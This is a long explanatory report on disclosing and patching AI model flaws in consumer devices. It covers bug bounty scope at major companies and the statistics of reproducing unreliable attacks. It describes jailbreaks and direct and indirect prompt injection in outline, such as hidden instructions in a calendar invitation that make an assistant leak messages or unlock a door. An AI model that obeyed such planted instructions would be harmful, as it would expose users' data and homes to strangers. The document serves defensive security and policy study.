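# Vulnerability disclosure and patching for AI model flaws in consumer devices

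## Model-level flaws in devices and how security flaws are normally handled

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a large amount of writing. Phones, computers, smart speakers, toys and the apps on them now use these models to answer questions, summarise messages and carry out small tasks. Often the company whose brand is on the product did not train the model. For example, Samsung's phones offer Google's Gemini, and an independent developer's iPhone app can use a model that Apple trained.

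Vulnerability disclosure developed around ordinary software. Someone who finds a security flaw tells the company responsible, the company repairs it, and the public eventually learns of it. A model-level flaw is a weakness in how a model responds to input, rather than an error in the surrounding code. Disclosure fits these flaws less well, though people disagree about how much the mismatch matters.

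### One request through a phone assistant

Suppose someone says to a phone, "Summarise my new messages and put any appointments in my calendar." That request is the user's input. The messages are outside content, written by other people and fetched by the assistant. Software combines both with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. It sets out the assistant's task and what it should refuse. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text and cannot reliably distinguish a developer's instruction from a sentence in someone's message. Content classifiers (separate models or filters) may check the text going into the model and the answer coming out. If the answer calls for an action, such as adding an appointment to the calendar, the assistant passes it to a tool, which is ordinary code with permission to carry out that action.

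Apple's version is a useful example because it was attacked by the research lab of RSAC, the company behind the RSA Conference on security. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes Apple Intelligence as a small model on the device combined with a larger one in a private cloud. Apps can reach the on-device model only through an interface that the operating system provides. Apple also appears to run an input filter and an output filter on each call. If either filter rejects the text, the call fails and the app gets no answer. RSAC inferred some of this from outside because Apple had published few details.

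Who owns each part varies by product. The table shows a typical split for an app that calls the device maker's own on-device model and for an assistant that relies on a cloud model.

| Part | App calling an on-device model | Assistant using a cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Anyone who can send a message or publish a page | The same |
| System prompt | App developer | Whoever built the assistant: device maker, app developer or model provider |
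| Model | Device maker, on the user's hardware | Model provider, on its own servers |
| Content classifiers | Device maker, in the operating system; the app developer may add more | Model provider; the device maker or app developer may add more |
| Tools and permissions | App developer, within limits that the operating system sets | Whoever built the assistant, within the same limits |

A device maker can also license another company's model and install it on the device. In any of these arrangements, the company that receives a complaint may be unable to change the part that caused the problem.

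### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid. For example, a user might get a cooking assistant that is restricted to discussing food to write a limerick about football. This is harmless, and the user is not a victim because they wanted the limerick. When the forbidden output is dangerous, the harm falls on whoever the user uses it against. Children are an exception, because a child who gets a toy to say something unsuitable is also the one who hears it.

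In a direct prompt injection, the user types text that the model follows instead of the developer's instructions. For example, a bookshop's assistant is instructed to reply formally, but a customer tells it to ignore that and talk like a pirate, and it does. The term overlaps heavily with "jailbreak", and people use the two loosely. When people distinguish them, a jailbreak gets the model to do something prohibited, while a direct injection replaces the developer's task, whether or not anything was prohibited. The company that runs the assistant is usually the one harmed, for instance when the assistant reveals its confidential instructions.

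In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a message, calendar entry or web page that the model will read on the user's behalf. For example, the description of a calendar invitation might contain an instruction for any assistant to end its reply with a joke about penguins. When the invited person asks for the day's schedule, the assistant gives it and adds the joke. If the hidden instruction were to send the attacker the person's private messages instead, a stranger could obtain them just because the user asked for their schedule.

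Real attacks do not always fit into just one of these categories. RSAC imagined an app that reads emails and web pages. An attacker controls part of what it reads and wants the app to show text that Apple's filters would normally block. The attacker would use indirect injection, but the result would look like a jailbreak. RSAC said the damage is limited by the data and functions that the developer has opened to the model, and by any further defences the developer has built. An app that only summarises can still mislead its reader, but the harm can be greater if the app can also send mail.

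### The usual path of a security flaw

Two international standards describe what a company should do with a vulnerability report. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing information about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's internal work of investigating the report, deciding its priority and repairing the flaw. Both are voluntary guidance. In 29147, ISO (2020) defines a vulnerability as behaviour of a product or service "that violates an implicit or explicit security policy", and a vendor as whoever is responsible for remediating it, which may be the developer, manufacturer, supplier, installer or provider. ISO is revising both standards. It registered the project for 29147 in October 2025 and has a working draft of a third edition of 30111.

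The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, the best-known coordinator of vulnerability reports, adapted the process in ISO/IEC 30111 based on its staff's experience. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Deployment, which a different party carries out, is the last phase because a fix protects nobody until it is applied to the systems in use.

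In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* with the US National Security Agency and counterpart bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The guide advises companies to answer a researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days. It also advises them to use a channel separate from customer support, where staff may undervalue a report or leak it by accident. Staff then triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real and how much risk it poses to users. After that, developers prepare a fix, let the researcher test it, and look for other flaws of the same class.

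Once a fix exists, the company assigns a CVE number (a public identifier for one vulnerability, which has its own criteria) and publishes an advisory on a date agreed with the researcher. The advisory should state the affected versions, root cause, severity and remedy, and credit the researcher if they consent. CISA also warns against silent fixes, which the company never discloses, and against non-disclosure agreements.

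Relations between researchers and vendors used to break down at that last step. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). So the team gave vendors a 90-day deadline, which other researchers have widely copied. If the vendor ships a fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90. A vendor that commits to a fix within the following two weeks can get a 14-day extension, and a flaw that attackers are already using gets seven days instead of 90. By the team's count, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws under the deadline by July 2025. That month Willis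 (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also publicly names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details.

One ordinary entry in the resulting public log, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, concerns a flaw in Samsung's image codecs, the software that decodes pictures on its phones. The team reported the flaw on 21 July 2026 and marked it as fixed on 6 October, 77 days later. The column for the first user device known to have the fix reads "Unknown". On 3 November, the log listed six reports past their deadline with no fix, four of them about Google's own Pixel phones.

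The security researcher Himanshu Anand criticizes the 90-day custom in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. He argues that it rests on assumptions that no longer hold because of AI, including that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only one who has. That last assumption doesn't fit Project Zero, which says it sets a deadline because attackers regularly find the same flaws. Anand's evidence does apply to the 30 days after a fix. Language models can now turn a released patch into a working attack in minutes, which leaves users who have not yet updated exposed for the rest of the month.

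Coordinators step in when a reporter cannot reach a company, or when there are too many companies to reach. CERT/CC has done this since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. As its *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes, staff analyse the report and try to verify it, decide whether to take it on, contact the vendor and start planning publication. They may decline a valid report because it is minor or because they are short of time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a shorter deadline than Google's. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists, though it allows for exceptions and negotiation.

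AI flaws are already reported through this channel. SC Media reported that the person who found a jailbreak of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o in November 2024 took it to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC published a note on it in January 2025.

### Where model-level flaws depart from the pattern

An engineer can fix an ordinary bug in an image decoder by finding the missing check and adding it, then show that the malformed image that triggered the bug no longer does any harm. Google Project Zero often sends the vendor a suggested patch along with its report. Nobody can fix a model flaw this way, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, distinguish between instructions a person has explicitly coded and probabilistic rules a system has learned from vast quantities of data.

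ISO lists replacing a file, changing a configuration and recompiling patched source code as typical remedies. Retraining a model literally replaces a file, but it can change the model's behaviour everywhere, including where nothing was wrong. So companies also add classifiers, rewrite system prompts or remove tools. Piao and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model can be "patched" at all.

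Attacks on many model-level flaws also work only some of the time. RSAC built 100 test prompts by randomly combining tasks, innocent text and forbidden outputs, and its attack succeeded on 76 of them. A reviewer who tried just one of those prompts would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing nothing wrong. That figure reflects differences between prompts, but even the same prompt can give different answers, because models commonly choose their words partly at random. Ordinary software has intermittent bugs too, particularly where the outcome depends on timing, but an engineer can usually find the condition that triggers the failure and, after fixing the bug, show that the failure can no longer occur. With a model, one failed attack after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

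Rewording is a harder problem, and it has less of a counterpart in conventional code. A company that blocks the exact text in a report leaves open a very large number of other sentences that might have the same effect. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) records that this jailbreak "can be initiated in a variety of ways", including two routes through the product. That is evidence of variety before a fix and does not by itself prove that the flaw came back after one. Still, it shows why the advice to look for other flaws of the same class is much harder to follow for AI models, since the class consists of everything a person could say to the same end.

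Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model could recur across dozens of products and services built on the same technology. Shared components have always caused this problem, and Project Zero's log includes video-decoding libraries that other companies build into their own products. Models add uncertainty about which version is where. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which people reach in several versions and modes through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the version and the access route to repair a flaw, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

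Some flaws in one company's model also affect other companies' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that affected a number of AI services. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal, and found that companies receiving a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to notify each one. Google Project Zero also declines by default to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen leaks and slower patches when reports circulate under embargo. That policy is sensible when one vendor can fix the flaw for everybody, but it works badly when a dozen app developers each need to change something. In that case, a coordinator is the obvious party to tell them.

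### The outcome-based view

Not everyone agrees that model-level flaws need special treatment. Piao and colleagues describe, without adopting, the view that whether an attacker broke a security property matters more than how they did it. Their example is a command that leaks sensitive data. It may work by SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's text as if it were a command, or by injecting instructions into a language model. On this view, the leak is a vulnerability the company has to deal with in either case.

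The existing standard supports this reading, because its definition of a vulnerability concerns behaviour and does not mention code. ISO adds that vulnerabilities often result from a failure to handle "untrusted or unexpected input" securely, which fairly describes an assistant obeying a stranger's calendar invitation. This reading also has a practical advantage, because when the harm is an unauthorised action, the company can often prevent it with ordinary code and leave the model unchanged. The code can make the assistant ask before it sends anything, or deny it access to the data.

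The argument seems right for indirect prompt injection, at least on whether to accept the report. It helps less with what comes afterwards, because a company that agrees it has a vulnerability must still reproduce something that fails one time in four and find out which products share the model.

The two views differ most clearly on jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak may leak nothing and trigger no action. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in 2024 that machine-learning models need their own disclosure process, one that covers more than security. Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw" in nearly the same terms that ISO uses for a vulnerability, except that the policy it violates may concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. Under ISO's wording, a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability only if a rule such as "do not write abuse"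 is a security policy, and the company that wrote the rule usually decides whether it is. Piao and colleagues found that jailbreaks are among the reports companies most often declare out of scope.

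## Which reports companies accept, reward and protect

The finding about jailbreaks comes from a survey of 264 AI companies. Piao and colleagues took the companies from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for nine categories of AI software, and counted each company once. They looked for a way to report security flaws to each company on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, where websites list a contact for security reports. Where a policy mentioned AI, they also checked archived copies to see how it had changed up to August 2025.

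The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies (36%). They may have missed a few, but they checked at least three places for each company and expect that anyone with a flaw to report would have had similar trouble. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that train models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel.

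### What AI companies put in scope

Few companies take a position on any particular attack, so the counts are small. Ten accept reports of prompt injection and four reject them. Three accept jailbreaks and eight reject them, while one accepts hallucinations (false model output presented as fact) and six reject them. Ten accept harmful or insecure output and twelve reject it. Nine accept AI flaws that expose data, eight accept flaws that bypass authorisation, and none reject either.

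Companies agree most about flaws defined by what the attacker gains, and least about flaws defined by what the model wrote. Piao and colleagues take this as support for the outcome-based view, which treats a leak the same way however the attacker caused it. But the categories overlap. A prompt injection that exposes someone's email is also a data-access flaw, and a company whose policy excludes prompt injection might well accept that report. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it has patched one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection.

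Of the companies with bounties, 33 publish what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty use the same scale as for other flaws, nine pay more than they do for most flaws of similar severity, and four pay less. None pays more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional one.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 companies proactive because these give researchers at least some guidance on where to send AI reports. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively invite AI reports and explain what they will and won't accept. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, only add AI products or attacks to the lists in their ordinary policies. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI, sent AI reports to a separate form or email address and paid nothing for them.

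The largest profile, with 115 companies, is "silent". These companies, which include Samsung and Huawei, have a policy that does not address AI, so a researcher has to guess whether they accept AI reports. Of the remaining 103 companies, classed as "restrictive", 96 have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. One of the seven, Tripadvisor, became the first company in the sample to mention AI in its policy when it excluded AI in December 2018.

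A company's silence is weak evidence that it refuses reports of AI flaws, as Cursor's patch shows. The bounty platform's own form offers AI categories for 49 of the silent companies. Samsung's label also needs qualifying, because SamMobile, a news site about the company, reported in 2024 that Samsung was launching a pilot rewards programme for AI security on its phones.

The sample is a bigger limitation for consumer devices, because it consists of companies that sell AI and leaves out the typical maker of talking toys or cheap smart speakers. Piao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to smaller companies that build products from off-the-shelf AI. A preliminary check suggested that such companies had not yet addressed AI flaws in their policies. The share of small device makers without a reporting channel could easily be higher than the 36% found in the sample.

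### Google and OpenAI

In October 2025, Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws. It covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The base reward goes up to $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000.

Google's rewards depend on the product and the harm. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as the Gemini app or Search, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, such as AI Studio, its tool for developers. For attacks that extract sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in both groups. In its other AI products, it pays up to $10,000 for either kind of attack.

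Google calls the attacks at the top of this scale "rogue actions". The technology site YugaTech gives the example of Google Home unlocking a resident's front door without notice. OODA Loop, a technology and security news service, mentions a similar, already-known flaw in which a poisoned Google Calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights.

SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both list prompt injections among Google's exclusions, which is confusing because the calendar attack is an indirect prompt injection. The exclusion makes sense only for injections that change what the model tells the person who typed them. Google made this distinction in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which previously covered AI flaws. Under those rules, as of March 2025, an injection was in scope if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or assets. Jailbreaks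 "in your own session" were out of scope. The newer programme seems to keep this distinction. People who find a jailbreak or other unwanted content are supposed to report it through the product's feedback function, with details such as the model and the context.

AI flaws still account for a small share of Google's bug bounty payments. Google began offering rewards for them in 2023 and had paid about $430,000 by October 2025. In 2025 alone, it paid a record $17.1 million in bounties of all kinds, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

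As of March 2025, a separate Google programme paid for flaws in Nest speakers, displays and the Nest x Yale door lock, while Google's general rules covered flaws in the online services behind them. A flaw that let hidden text in a calendar entry make a speaker open that lock would therefore probably count as an AI flaw rather than a device flaw, despite its physical effect.

OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, alongside its security bounty, for reports of serious harm that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI (2026) accepts attacks in which someone else's text takes over a victim's agent (an assistant that can act for the user, for instance in a browser) and makes it leak information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account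 bans. If a researcher submits a report to the wrong programme, staff can move it to the other.

OpenAI still treats jailbreaks as out of scope, giving the example of getting a model to use rude language. But it runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join. It will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This policy differs considerably from the one Piao and colleagues recorded, under which OpenAI took AI reports through a separate channel and paid nothing for them.

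### Apple, Samsung and other device makers

Apple pays up to $2 million for a report, but mostly for ways to break into a device. Its reward list of October 2026 describes attacks by where they start and what they reach, for example from a malicious web page to the core of the operating system. The list has no category for prompt injection, jailbreaks or Siri's answers. The category closest to AI is Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind Apple Intelligence. Rewards there run from $50,000, for data exposed by a configuration mistake, to $1 million, for a remote attack that runs the attacker's own code. Both rewards are for defeating the servers' security, not for misleading the model.

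A prompt injection might still earn a reward. Apple promises in its guidelines to consider any issue "with security impact to users", even if it fits no bounty category. The report must explain which security or privacy mechanism the attacker bypassed and give a reliable way to reproduce the problem. An injection that got Siri to forward someone's private messages could plausibly meet that test. RSAC's attack got forbidden text past Apple's filters, so payment for a similar attack presumably depends on whether Apple regards those filters as a security mechanism. Apple does not pay for flaws in third-party software and tells researchers to report them to the developer.

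Samsung's mobile programme covers the phones and other mobile devices that still get security updates, along with services that include its assistant Bixby. Samsung reserves the top reward of $1 million for severe attacks, such as unlocking a phone and extracting all the user's data. None of the scenarios it announced concerns a model's behaviour. In 2025 the company paid $879,770 for about 450 valid reports, an average of about $2,000 each, according to Samsung Mobile Security's annual report.

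Piao and colleagues describe the policies of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta up to August 2025. By then, Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other company, mainly to adjust how it rates flaws and how much it pays for them. The study classifies whole companies, so it does not show how each would treat a flaw in a particular Echo speaker or pair of smart glasses.

| Company | Date of rules | Products | Treatment of model-level flaws |
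|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 (devices: March 2025) | Gemini apps, Search, Workspace and other AI features; Nest speakers and displays under separate rules | Pays if an attack changes a victim's account or leaks data; excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | ChatGPT Agent, browser and similar agents | Pays for reliable injections that harm another user; excludes jailbreaks except in private campaigns |
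| Apple | June and October 2026 | Phones, tablets, computers, watches, headsets, TV boxes and Private Cloud Compute | No category of their own; considers anything with a security impact on users |
| Samsung | September 2026 | Phones, tablets, wearables and services such as Bixby | No separate rules in the September notices; requires a working demonstration of security impact |
| Microsoft | August 2025 | Company-wide classification | Invites AI reports and rates them on a separate severity scale |
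| Meta | August 2025 | Company-wide classification | Invites AI reports; excludes problems that researchers cannot reproduce consistently |
| Amazon | August 2025 | Company-wide classification | Lists AI within its ordinary policy; treats some unwanted output as a matter of responsible use |

A researcher who gets an assistant to unlock a stranger's door therefore has an obvious place to report it at Google, and a reasonable case at Apple or Samsung. None of the four companies with rules from the past 14 months clearly offers a reward for getting an assistant to write something vile.

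### AI-written reports and Samsung's new requirements

Over the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies made reporting harder because people now use language models to look for bugs and write reports, and many submit them without checking them. The changes had little to do with flaws in the companies' own models.

In June, Apple limited how many security bug reports researchers can submit, with a 30-day "cool-off period", and researchers who want a higher quota have to ask for it. Mendes (2026), in *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, links the change to models that have become good at finding and exploiting flaws, so some of the reports are valid. In October, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its programme for open-source software, but the pause doesn't cover its programme for AI flaws. The cause was mainly a surge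 of invalid submissions that overwhelmed reviewers, as described by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google had already complained in March about reports of bugs that an AI had made up, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*.

Samsung published the most detailed response, in three notices that took effect on 9 September 2026. The main one, from Samsung Mobile Security, requires every report to include a working proof of concept, a demonstration that carries out the attack and shows a concrete security impact. Samsung no longer accepts reports based only on reading code, and it doesn't reward a demonstration that only crashes a program unless the researcher can show that the crash leads to something worse. The attack must also follow a route that a real attacker could use, so feeding bad data directly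 into an internal component, bypassing the product's normal checks, does not count. Samsung bases severity on what the demonstration achieves and generally ignores claims about what else might be possible.

Researchers must also fill in a standard template with the vulnerability, the test environment and the steps to reproduce it, and delete the example values, according to the template guide from Samsung Mobile Security. Samsung will still fix a well-demonstrated flaw reported without a template, but it cuts the base reward substantially. For a serious flaw in a phone or tablet, a complete template can bring the total to twice the base reward. According to the reward notice from Samsung Mobile Security, this bonus does not apply to wearables or to flaws on servers, so flaws in an assistant whose model runs in the cloud would often not qualify.

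Samsung limits how many reports each person can submit per month, based on their history and the quality of their reports. They can submit more as Samsung resolves their open reports, and Samsung may exempt people with a strong record from the limit.

These rules suit prompt injection fairly well. The proof of concept can be as simple as a calendar invitation and a recording of what the assistant did next, and the attack route is realistic because anyone can send an invitation. The rule on duplicates is harder to apply. Samsung closes a report that has the same root cause and impact as an earlier one. Two overflows in an image decoder usually have separate causes that an engineer can identify, but two injections in Bixby might both result from the model's inability to tell data from instructions. The first report could then make later ones ineligible for a reward, even when the attacks need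 quite different defences. Samsung's notices do not address this problem and mention AI only as a tool for writing reports.

Apple may stop processing someone's reports for 180 days if they keep submitting ineligible ones, including unvalidated AI findings, and may permanently remove that person after more than two such pauses. During a pause, Apple still reviews reports that capture a Target Flag, a marker inside the operating system that proves how far the attacker got, or that include a complete virtual copy of the system showing the problem. A prompt injection may never reach a Target Flag because it misuses permissions the assistant already has, so a paused researcher with a genuine finding of this type would have to build the virtual copy.

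*Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) raises the concern that Apple's limit will delay credible reports. Such delays seem likely to affect newcomers most at both companies, since they have no track record to earn them a larger quota. Still, some limit seems hard to avoid when a bad report takes almost no effort to write and staff have to spend time rejecting it.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

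In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI argued that model security problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A company that paid bounties for jailbreaks would also face an endless supply of them.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for an adult who gets a phone to write an obscene poem, but not for a child with a talking toy or for people whom a user harms with the output. OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risk only make sense if some jailbreaks matter outside the session in which they happen. RSAC imagined another case, in which an attacker uses hidden instructions to show someone else forbidden text. Under Google's March 2025 rules, that would have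 counted only if it changed the victim's account or assets, or if a tool's answer was used in a decision that directly affected them. An attack that only made the assistant abusive to the victim would probably not have counted.

The lack of a discrete fix is a weaker reason to reject jailbreak reports than it seems, because prompt injection also lacks one and more companies accept reports of it than reject them. Companies can accept prompt injection reports because ordinary code can contain the damage. With a jailbreak, the damage is the text itself, so there is no later step to block and companies have to filter the text, as content classifiers do. Anthropic expanded its bounty on the view that outside testing improves such safeguards, according to Piao and colleagues.

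Google's own practice also weakens the argument. Its abuse programme pays for reports of abuse risks, which its rules describe as "often inherent to product features" and contrast with security flaws that need a fix. One example is a way to shift a business's rating on Google Maps with a large volume of fake reviews. As of March 2025, Google would pay up to $13,337 for a flaw like that, although the remedy is better protection against misuse at scale and nobody expects it to eliminate the problem. It is not obvious why the lack of a complete fix should rule out rewards for jailbreaks when Google already pays for flaws like this one.

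The endless supply of jailbreaks is a much better reason. Rewording a successful jailbreak can produce another one, and a language model can do the rewording. Paying for each one would mean buying rewordings of the same attack, when companies can barely keep up with ordinary bug reports. That is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a company could still accept reports of them and pay for the important ones. OpenAI limits the type of harm covered and who can take part. One programme in the study concentrates on "universal jailbreaks", which work on nearly any forbidden request and are much rarer.

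Critics of the exclusion worry about where the rejected reports go. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, though a gap would remain even after a large correction. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours embarrassing chatbot answers over flaws that a company quietly fixed. Many of the incidents also involved no jailbreak, since a model can produce false or offensive text without anyone attacking it.

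People can report content to Google and OpenAI through the product, but a feedback button is a poor substitute for a disclosure programme. Among the policies that mention AI, 65% make a commitment about how the company will respond, usually a timetable. A feedback button normally comes with no timetable, no credit for the finder and no agreed publication date, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone acted on the report. A parent whose child's toy has said something alarming would probably contact customer support instead, a channel CISA advises companies not to use for flaw reports.

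Piao and colleagues recommend that companies create a dedicated way to report safety problems, monitor trends, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They do not ask companies to include harmful content in their bounty programs. That seems right, since companies have a decent case for not paying for most jailbreaks but a weak one for keeping no record that outsiders can check.

### Legal protection for researchers

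Testing a company's AI assistant can break the law or a contract, because many countries criminalise unauthorised access to computer systems and a product's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the programme's rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't.

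Policies that mention AI are more thorough in almost every respect, including how clearly they define their scope, and a company that has put that much work into its policy is more likely to have dealt with legal risk as well. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI made companies more generous. The percentages also leave out companies with no policy. Of all 264 companies, about 54, or roughly one in five, promised researchers legal protection.

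Policies often require researchers to obey the law. Among the policies that do not mention AI, 36% include this requirement, and three quarters of those name no particular law. Google's abuse rules, for instance, required researchers to target only their own accounts and said that testing "must not violate any law". This is fair, but it leaves researchers to work out whether an experiment with hidden instructions counts as unauthorised access, a question that a safe harbour is supposed to settle for them.

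A safe harbour normally covers only the research that a programme permits, so a person who tests jailbreaks where the company has excluded them may lose both the legal protection and the reward. A company can also waive only its own claims, so a toy maker's promise not to sue does not bind the company whose model is inside the toy. OpenAI's bounty has a similar problem, because it requires tests involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third party involved.

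Rewards can also restrict what a researcher may publish. Apple pays nothing to anyone who discloses a flaw before the company has released an update with a security advisory. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days, but a researcher who kept to Project Zero's deadline would forfeit the reward if Apple took much longer. The condition is particularly awkward for model-level flaws, because Apple could deal with one by adjusting a filter on its servers and never issue an advisory. A researcher who wanted to stay eligible might then have to wait indefinitely to publish.

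## Reproducing an unreliable flaw and rating its severity

Once a company accepts a report, its triage team has to reproduce the flaw. Attacks on models often work only some of the time, so a prompt injection that worked on the researcher's phone may fail on the company's even though the report is valid.

### What the triage team needs to know

The team needs the exact version of the model, the mode it was running in (such as extended reasoning), and its settings. The main setting is temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. An app developer can often set the temperature, but someone using a phone's built-in assistant usually can't see it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also want the reporter's location, because local laws differ.

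Context is harder to copy, because whether an injected message works can depend on the earlier conversation, anything the assistant has stored about the user, and the other messages it has fetched. An injection that works among three messages may fail among two hundred. A careful researcher therefore uses a test account filled with invented messages and sends the company the account's full contents. The device's software version also matters, because it can determine which on-device model, filters and confirmation prompts the phone has.

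The report should also give the number of trials, including failures. A screen recording of one success proves that the attack can work but is very weak evidence of how often it does. The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as a success, for instance whether preparing to unlock a door and then asking for confirmation is enough. Each trial should start in a new conversation, since a model may repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation.

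A provider can change a cloud model, its classifiers or its system prompt at any time without changing the product's name or anything on the phone, so a flaw that was validly reported may no longer reproduce. Suppose an injection works in 12 of 20 tries, and a week later the company gets no successes in 20. This would be practically impossible if the true rate were still near 60%, so something must differ between the two tests. The company can't tell from the failures alone whether an update removed the flaw or only broke that wording. It would have to rerun the attack on the old version, which a device maker may be unable to do if the model belongs to someone else. This is easier with an on-device model, because the company can usually put the old software on a test phone. With a cloud model, the provider can at least use the date and time of each trial to check what it was running.

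Few reporters will supply all this unprompted, and reporting forms vary widely in length. Longpre and colleagues counted 53 fields on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and seven on OpenAI's bug bounty form. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail. The researchers' own form has six required fields and expands to as many as 30 depending on the answers.

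A triage team should not try to reproduce some flaws. If a model generates sexual images of children, merely possessing the evidence may be a crime, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. Microsoft's security team does not accept such reports and directs people to other channels.

### How many trials are enough

RSAC's attack succeeded against Apple's filters in 76 of 100 trials, so its estimated success rate is 76%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval of about 67% to 83% for this result. Five successes in ten trials would give 24% to 76%, which is barely informative. RSAC used a different prompt in each trial, so its interval describes the average success rate for prompts of that type, and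 a triage team can't use it to determine how often any one prompt works.

An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. If an attack works 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Twenty tries on the same phone may not be independent, because the owner might notice the strange messages, or the model might respond to the same text the same way each time. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can avoid much of this problem by sending the message to 20 different people.

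That 36% is also a problem for a company testing a fix, because it is the chance that 20 repeats of the attack would all fail even if the fix did nothing. The table shows the highest plausible success rate after a run of failures, meaning the attack success rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time.

| Failures in a row after a fix | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
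| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For longer runs, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. A true rate of 3% might be tolerable for an attack that makes an assistant talk like a pirate. But if an attack leaks private messages and someone sends it to a million phones, a 3% rate means 30,000 victims. Engineers can automate thousands of trials, which costs little on a cloud model but takes longer on physical devices. Even 3,000 failed attempts in a row are evidence only about the wording and context that the engineers tested.

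### OpenAI's 50% threshold

OpenAI's bounty program requires that an attack on a user's agent work at least half the time, which makes triage quick. An attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, while one that works 5% of the time needs 59 tries to reach a 95% chance. Quick triage matters to a company flooded with AI-written reports.

A 50% threshold is much too high, though, for judging the danger of attacks that are easy to repeat. An injected calendar invitation that works 5% of the time would compromise about 500 people if an attacker sent it to 10,000. The threshold makes more sense when the attacker has only one chance, for example because a failed attempt alerts the victim.

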